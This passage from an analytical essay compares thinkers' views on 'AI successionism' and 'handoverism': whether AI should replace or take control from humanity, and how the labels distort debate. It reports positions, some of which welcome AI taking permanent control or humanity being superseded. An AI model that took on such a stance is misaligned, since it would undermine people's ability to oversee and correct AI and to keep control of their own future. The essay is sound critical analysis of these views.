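| Faggella | Perhaps; he opposes destroying them | Not in the long run | It is not one of his conditions for a successor | Good if the successor is worthy |
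| Sutton | Perhaps, and some may become AI-enhanced | No | Yes, change should be voluntary | Both |
| Verdon | His critics and followers disagree | He doesn't try to protect it | He argues from physics and competition instead | He wants intelligence to spread, whatever it is made of |
| Barnett | Yes, preferably in comfort | Not in the long run | Yes, through law and trade | He expects AIs to run most of the world, and thinks a peaceful transfer of power good or neutral |
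| Salib and Goldstein | Yes, that is the aim | Yes, while they can enforce the law | Humans grant the rights, then both sides make contracts | Neither |
| Alexander's handover | Yes | No, in the fullest version | "We" must be satisfied that the AI is aligned | Neither, though AI rule might be good |
| Transhumanists who want to merge | As transformed people; those who refuse might die out | Yes, if merged people count as human | Usually, for each person's own merger | They welcome transformation |

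Nobody in the table says that all humans should die, but Faggella, Sutton and Verdon don't make human survival a condition of success. The answers about consent are harder to compare. Barnett requires willing buyers and sellers, Alexander requires a judgement from an unspecified "we", and a man who uploads his mind consents only for himself.

### Who counts under each definition

| | Critch | Samuel | Control successionism | Experiential successionism |
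|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faggella | Out | In | In | In |
| Sutton | Out | In | In | Probably in |
| Verdon | Out | Probably in | Probably in | Unclear |
| Barnett | Out | Out | Partly in | Unclear |
| Salib and Goldstein | Out | Out | Out | They take no position |
| Alexander's handover | Out | Out | In, for the fullest version | Handover doesn't require it |
| Transhumanists who want to merge | In only if they foresee and accept everyone else's extinction | Mostly out | Out, if merged people count as human | Depends on whether uploads count as living humans |

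Andrew Critch's definition excludes everyone named here, because none of them is known to both expect human extinction within our lifetimes and accept it. Critch had in mind the colleagues who told him privately that humanity should go, and the companies that wouldn't care if it did. His estimate therefore doesn't show how many developers agree with Sutton.

Samuel's definition fits Faggella and Sutton best, since she was describing people like them. But Faggella fits only on a loose reading of the last clause, about accepting our extinction, because he opposes destroying people, though he expects every species to end someday. Barnett comes close to fitting it. He thinks it unfair to deny capable AIs the freedoms of adults, and he doesn't treat human control as the main goal, but he thinks human extinction would be very bad.

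The label "control successionism" covers both Faggella and Alexander, although Alexander wants an AI that looks after people and Faggella wants one that goes beyond them. Their positions share an important risk, which is that people might be unable to change course if either man got his way and it turned out badly. Barnett fits the label only partly, because he doesn't object to people having some control, only to their insisting on it.

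The experiential definition is the easiest to meet, since it only requires a judgment about a possible world. Even a fierce opponent of succession might admit that a galaxy of happy, conscious AIs could be better than a miserable human civilisation.

No position in the table clearly meets all four definitions, and only Salib and Goldstein's meets none.

### What the label is good for

The familiar labels in this debate concern speed. An accelerationist wants powerful AI sooner and someone who favours a pause wants it later, but you can't tell from either preference whether the person minds humanity being replaced. Mechanize's founders want rapid automation so that people can have cures and longer lives. Faggella calls the current race reckless, yet he wants something other than humanity to direct the future eventually. A word for disagreement about replacement is useful because it could easily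 be mistaken for disagreement about what will happen. Sutton and Dwarkesh Patel agreed on every step of a forecast and still felt very differently about the result.

A view with a name is also easier to argue with. *A case against successionism for galaxy brain Gavin* defines successionism as the view that it would be acceptable for advanced AI to destroy human civilisation because "it's just the next step in evolution". It then tries to answer successionists on their own terms by arguing that destroying humanity doesn't take an especially advanced mind, since humans have been able to do it for decades. An AI might therefore destroy us and still lack the traits it needed to flourish without us, and all progress would then end.

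This should worry anyone who assumes that whatever defeats us must be better than us. It has less force against Faggella, who would also reject such an AI. The definition also includes a weak reason for welcoming replacement, so it excludes people who have better reasons. Derek Shiller, for example, would accept extinction through falling birth rates for the sake of better lives, and his argument doesn't depend on evolution.

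Names also help outsiders question powerful people. Within three weeks of Ruxandra Teslo's essay on handover, leaders at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had publicly opposed the idea. Her essay may not have been the cause, and Castro reports that Dario Amodei was responding to Axios. But he would have struggled to disavow the view if nobody had described it. A journalist could now usefully ask the same leaders whether they would mind AI replacing humanity.

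### The motte-and-bailey complaint

Jan Kulveit has another reason for wanting the view out in the open. He thinks its defenders often use a motte-and-bailey, a trick in which someone makes a bold claim (the bailey) but retreats to a safer one (the motte) when challenged. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named it after a type of medieval castle, where people lived in a courtyard that was hard to defend and retreated to a tower on a mound when attacked.

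*The Memetics of AI Successionism* identifies the bailey as the claim that "forms of succession likely to happen if we don't prevent them are good". The motte is that some form of succession may happen and might even be desirable. Suppose AI could replace humanity in a hundred equally likely ways, only five of them good. The motte would be true, but letting events take their course would have a 95 per cent chance of ending badly.

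Kulveit doesn't give an example of anyone making this retreat. Sutton may come closest, since he sounded much surer of a good outcome in Singapore than he did with Patel. But that isn't quite a retreat from one claim to the other, because he may have been less careful in one place or changed his mind. To support the charge, a critic would need to show someone defending the bold claim with evidence for the modest one.

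Kulveit accepts part of the motte, saying that some future version of humanity may want to hand over. One of his readers thought this conceded too much. The reader predicted that many successionists would say they had only ever meant that AI will probably take over one day and we should prepare for it. The reader also thought that most people would not want their descendants to dwindle away, even if humans had become as intelligent as they ever could.

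Critics can use a motte-and-bailey too. They can claim that successionists are content for everyone to die and, if someone objects that a particular person has never said so, retreat to the claim that he is open to AIs having more power than humans. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* makes this easy because it counts mere openness to replacement as successionism, while readers who first met the word in Critch's post will assume it involves extinction.

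### Guilt by association

The label does the most harm to people whose proposals sound like succession but have a different aim. Salib and Goldstein want AIs to have the right to own property and make contracts so that AIs and humans have less reason to attack each other. Someone who associates "rights for AIs" with successionism may conclude that Salib and Goldstein care more about machines than people. If their game-theoretic model is even roughly accurate, dismissing the proposal for that reason could make a war between humans and AIs more likely.

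The label could also put people off studying AI welfare. Kulveit counts arguments that AIs are or soon will be conscious, and appeals to extend moral concern beyond our species, among the raw materials of successionism. He takes the possibility of AI consciousness seriously, so he can't want the research to stop. But a scientist who tests whether an AI can suffer might reasonably fear that colleagues will see her work as support for successionism. Even people who are certain that humans should stay in charge need her results, because if AIs can suffer, a human government that never looked into it could cause suffering on an enormous scale.

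No one knows how much the label discourages such work. The Blue Rose poll suggests that AI rights would be unpopular even without the label. Many people also find the idea of a suffering computer silly.

Some evidence suggests that using the word can end a conversation. Teslo uses "successionism" for the views of people who welcome our demise and writes, "There is little I can say to those who welcome humanity's extinction". She then turns to the people who want humanity to survive. This is a sensible way to organise an essay about handover, and she carefully separates the two groups. A less careful writer who put Barnett in the first group would give readers a reason to skip his argument, including his answer to how people would eat.

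### Ngo's warning

Richard Ngo worried that Kulveit's essay would escalate a conflict. He commented that one could see it as an example of "the 'AI safety' memeplex developing a new weapon", meaning the practice of explaining an opponent's views by how ideas spread. He thought this was "significantly more sophisticated" than calling people who fear AI neurotic.

Ngo used the word "successionism" himself and wasn't objecting to it, but his comment shows how easily the label spreads to people with other views. He began by discussing AI successionism, then suggested that someone could write much the same essay with "AI safety" in place of "AI accelerationism", and called the other side accelerationists. Yet many accelerationists want AI quickly because they expect it to be good for people. If someone as careful as Ngo can conflate the two in a comment about fairness, newspaper readers probably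 will too.

He also described making a similar mistake when he wrote an essay that introduced a general idea about political power by using it to explain "wokeness". He had since become reluctant to send the essay to people who might not share his politics. Arguments against successionism could have the same problem. An AI developer who is undecided about humanity's future may need them most, but may stop reading once he sees that they are about people like him.

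Other comments on the essay suggest Ngo had reason to worry. One reader had spent an hour turning Kulveit's arguments into slogans, including "AI Replacement is Literally Fascism". After reading Ngo's comment, the reader felt "kinda bad for essentially manufacturing ammunition". Another asked what the harm was, arguing that surviving means winning and winning means fighting. A third warned that blunt slogans can polarise people.

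Another reader said that preventing succession mattered far more than understanding how sets of ideas spread. The reader wrote of people who don't share this priority, "I instinctively model them as not valuing my life". That is a drastic conclusion about someone who may only disagree about how to prevent succession.

However, the hostility doesn't depend on the word "successionist". One of Mechanize's founders has complained that a prominent effective altruist publicly called him a traitor for starting an AI company, and critics who dropped the label could still use insults like that. And if some developers really would accept everyone's death, as Critch reports, their colleagues have good reason to be alarmed, whatever they call that view.

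### Torres's opposite complaint

Émile Torres thinks the label covers too few people. In an October 2026 newsletter, Torres calls it "dangerously misleading" because readers may conclude that AI successionists are the only people in Silicon Valley who want our species to be replaced. Many technologists reject AI successionism but hope that humans will turn themselves into something else. They want to merge with machines or upload their minds, and to share in a digital civilisation that spreads through the universe.

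Torres calls the wider family of views pro-extinctionism and connects it with "TESCREAL", an acronym for a group of overlapping movements that includes transhumanism and effective altruism. Torres considers TESCREAL the orthodox worldview of Silicon Valley, and expects its adherents to argue more and more openly about which type of extinction is best, and no longer about whether extinction is good.

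Sam Altman is one of Torres's examples. He has argued that merging with machines is the only way "we" will "survive" superintelligence, and has signed up with the company Nectome to have his brain digitised if he dies too soon. This shows that Altman wants the option of becoming digital, but not that he wants people who would rather stay biological to disappear.

The case against Amodei is even weaker. Torres quotes him as writing that faster medical progress might let people greatly extend their lives or "radically modify human biology", and that uploaded minds "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations". Amodei adds that uploading carries risks. Torres thinks Amodei would probably never say in public that our biological species should die out, but still cites him as an example of a pro-extinctionist who isn't an AI successionist.

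Torres can apply the label to Amodei's words only by adding a prediction that posthumans would not keep ordinary humans around for long. That prediction may be right, but someone who doesn't share it isn't in favour of the outcome it describes. By the same reasoning, a person who believed that all advanced AI leads to extinction could call every AI developer a pro-extinctionist. Torres uses better terms in the same newsletter, which contrasts the coexistence view with a "replacement view".

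Torres is nevertheless right that a definition limited to AI leaves something out. A family who wanted to stay biological might be no safer in a world run by uploaded billionaires than in one run by machines built from scratch, even though the billionaires began as humans.

"Pro-extinctionism" could also describe two people who support the same plan but disagree about whether it involves any deaths. If everyone freely uploaded, our biological species would end. Nobody would die if the uploads really were the same people, but everyone would if they were only copies.

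### Handoverism, handoff and unionism

One clear advantage of "handoverism" over the older term "successionism" is that it doesn't suggest that anybody dies. The word reached a wider audience on 16 November 2026, when the venture capitalist Bill Gurley posted about it. Its meaning has already begun to blur, as the meaning of "successionism" did.

Parekh explains handoverism as the idea that humanity "will, or should" hand control of its future to AI. Teslo's lab employee expects AI rule but would not choose it, so he is a handoverist under the "will" half of that definition but not under the "should" half. The definition Williams uses excludes people who only forecast AI rule, and it requires the AI to be all-powerful. It clearly covers Alexander's godlike AI, but it may not cover his Kemalist AI if that AI would step in only during emergencies.

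Mowshowitz asks how far AI companies' plans are "functionally similar" to letting their AIs take over the world for good reasons. His question is about where a plan would lead, and a company's leaders could sincerely oppose handover and still have a plan that ends in one. That helps explain much of the quarrel over Amodei. He may be honest about his beliefs, as Mowshowitz thinks he is, and Anthropic may still have no reliable way to avoid the outcome he rejects. So asking whether his plan would lead to handover is fair, even if he doesn't deserve to be called a handoverist.

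Some proposals fit neither label. An essay from the research organisation Forethought defends a "handoff" to AIs that pursue what is good. One of its suggestions is a deal in which today's values govern the region of space around us while AIs use distant regions to produce as much value as possible. If humans kept the whole Milky Way, they would have more room than they could easily use, but the AIs would get nearly all of the universe, which contains at least a hundred billion other galaxies. Humans would keep control of their own future but have almost no say over the future as a whole.

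The essay also argues that a handoff doesn't need to produce an ideal future, only a better one than we would get otherwise, and that human values would change greatly over long periods anyway. Critics of a handoff could accept both points and still object that people can argue about each change in their values as it comes, and may lose that chance if AIs make the decisions.

Some of Kulveit's readers preferred "unionist" for people who want humans and AIs to share a future, and "separatist" for people like him. These names are less insulting than "successionist", and one side chose its own name, whereas the people called successionists did not. But "separatist" describes Kulveit poorly. He objects to letting AIs replace us but doesn't ask humans and AIs to live apart, and he thanks several AI models for comments on his essay.

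"Unionist" also obscures the question of human survival, which made "successionism" worth naming. One reader who used the term hoped for a balanced union and wanted humanity to survive. Another relied on the insurance argument and saw the AI preserving us as a possible bonus. If humans died out, the first reader's union would have failed, but the second reader would still have got some of what he wanted.

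### What a fairer vocabulary would distinguish

A fairer vocabulary would first distinguish between people being killed, choosing to have no children, and becoming something new. It would also include the timescale, as Critch's description did.

More precise terms would distinguish expecting replacement from putting up with it, welcoming it or working to bring it about. They would also preserve the conditions people attach to their views. Faggella's podcast interview *Martin Rees*, with the British cosmologist and former president of the Royal Society, is subtitled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". Dropping the first half would turn a conditional claim into a demand. "Step aside" is also vague, because it could mean giving up political power or ceasing to exist.

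Descriptions of control should specify what people would lose control over and whether they could get it back. Voters who let an AI set interest rates, and can dismiss it next year, are in a different position from people who have given an AI permanent command of the army. Descriptions of consent should likewise specify who has to agree and what happens to those who refuse.

The moral status of AIs needs to stay separate from any claim they have to succeed humanity, as in Paul Christiano's distinction between moral patients and good successors. If people commonly made this distinction, a scientist could report that an AI suffers without anyone assuming that she wants to be ruled by it.

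In these terms, Barnett expects AIs to run most of the world, would accept this if humans agreed to it through law and trade, and would regard mass death as very bad. Sutton thinks succession is both inevitable and good, wants it to be voluntary, and doesn't believe that what matters about humanity would end with biological humans. These descriptions are longer than "successionist", but they show a reader who objects to either man's view which part to argue with.
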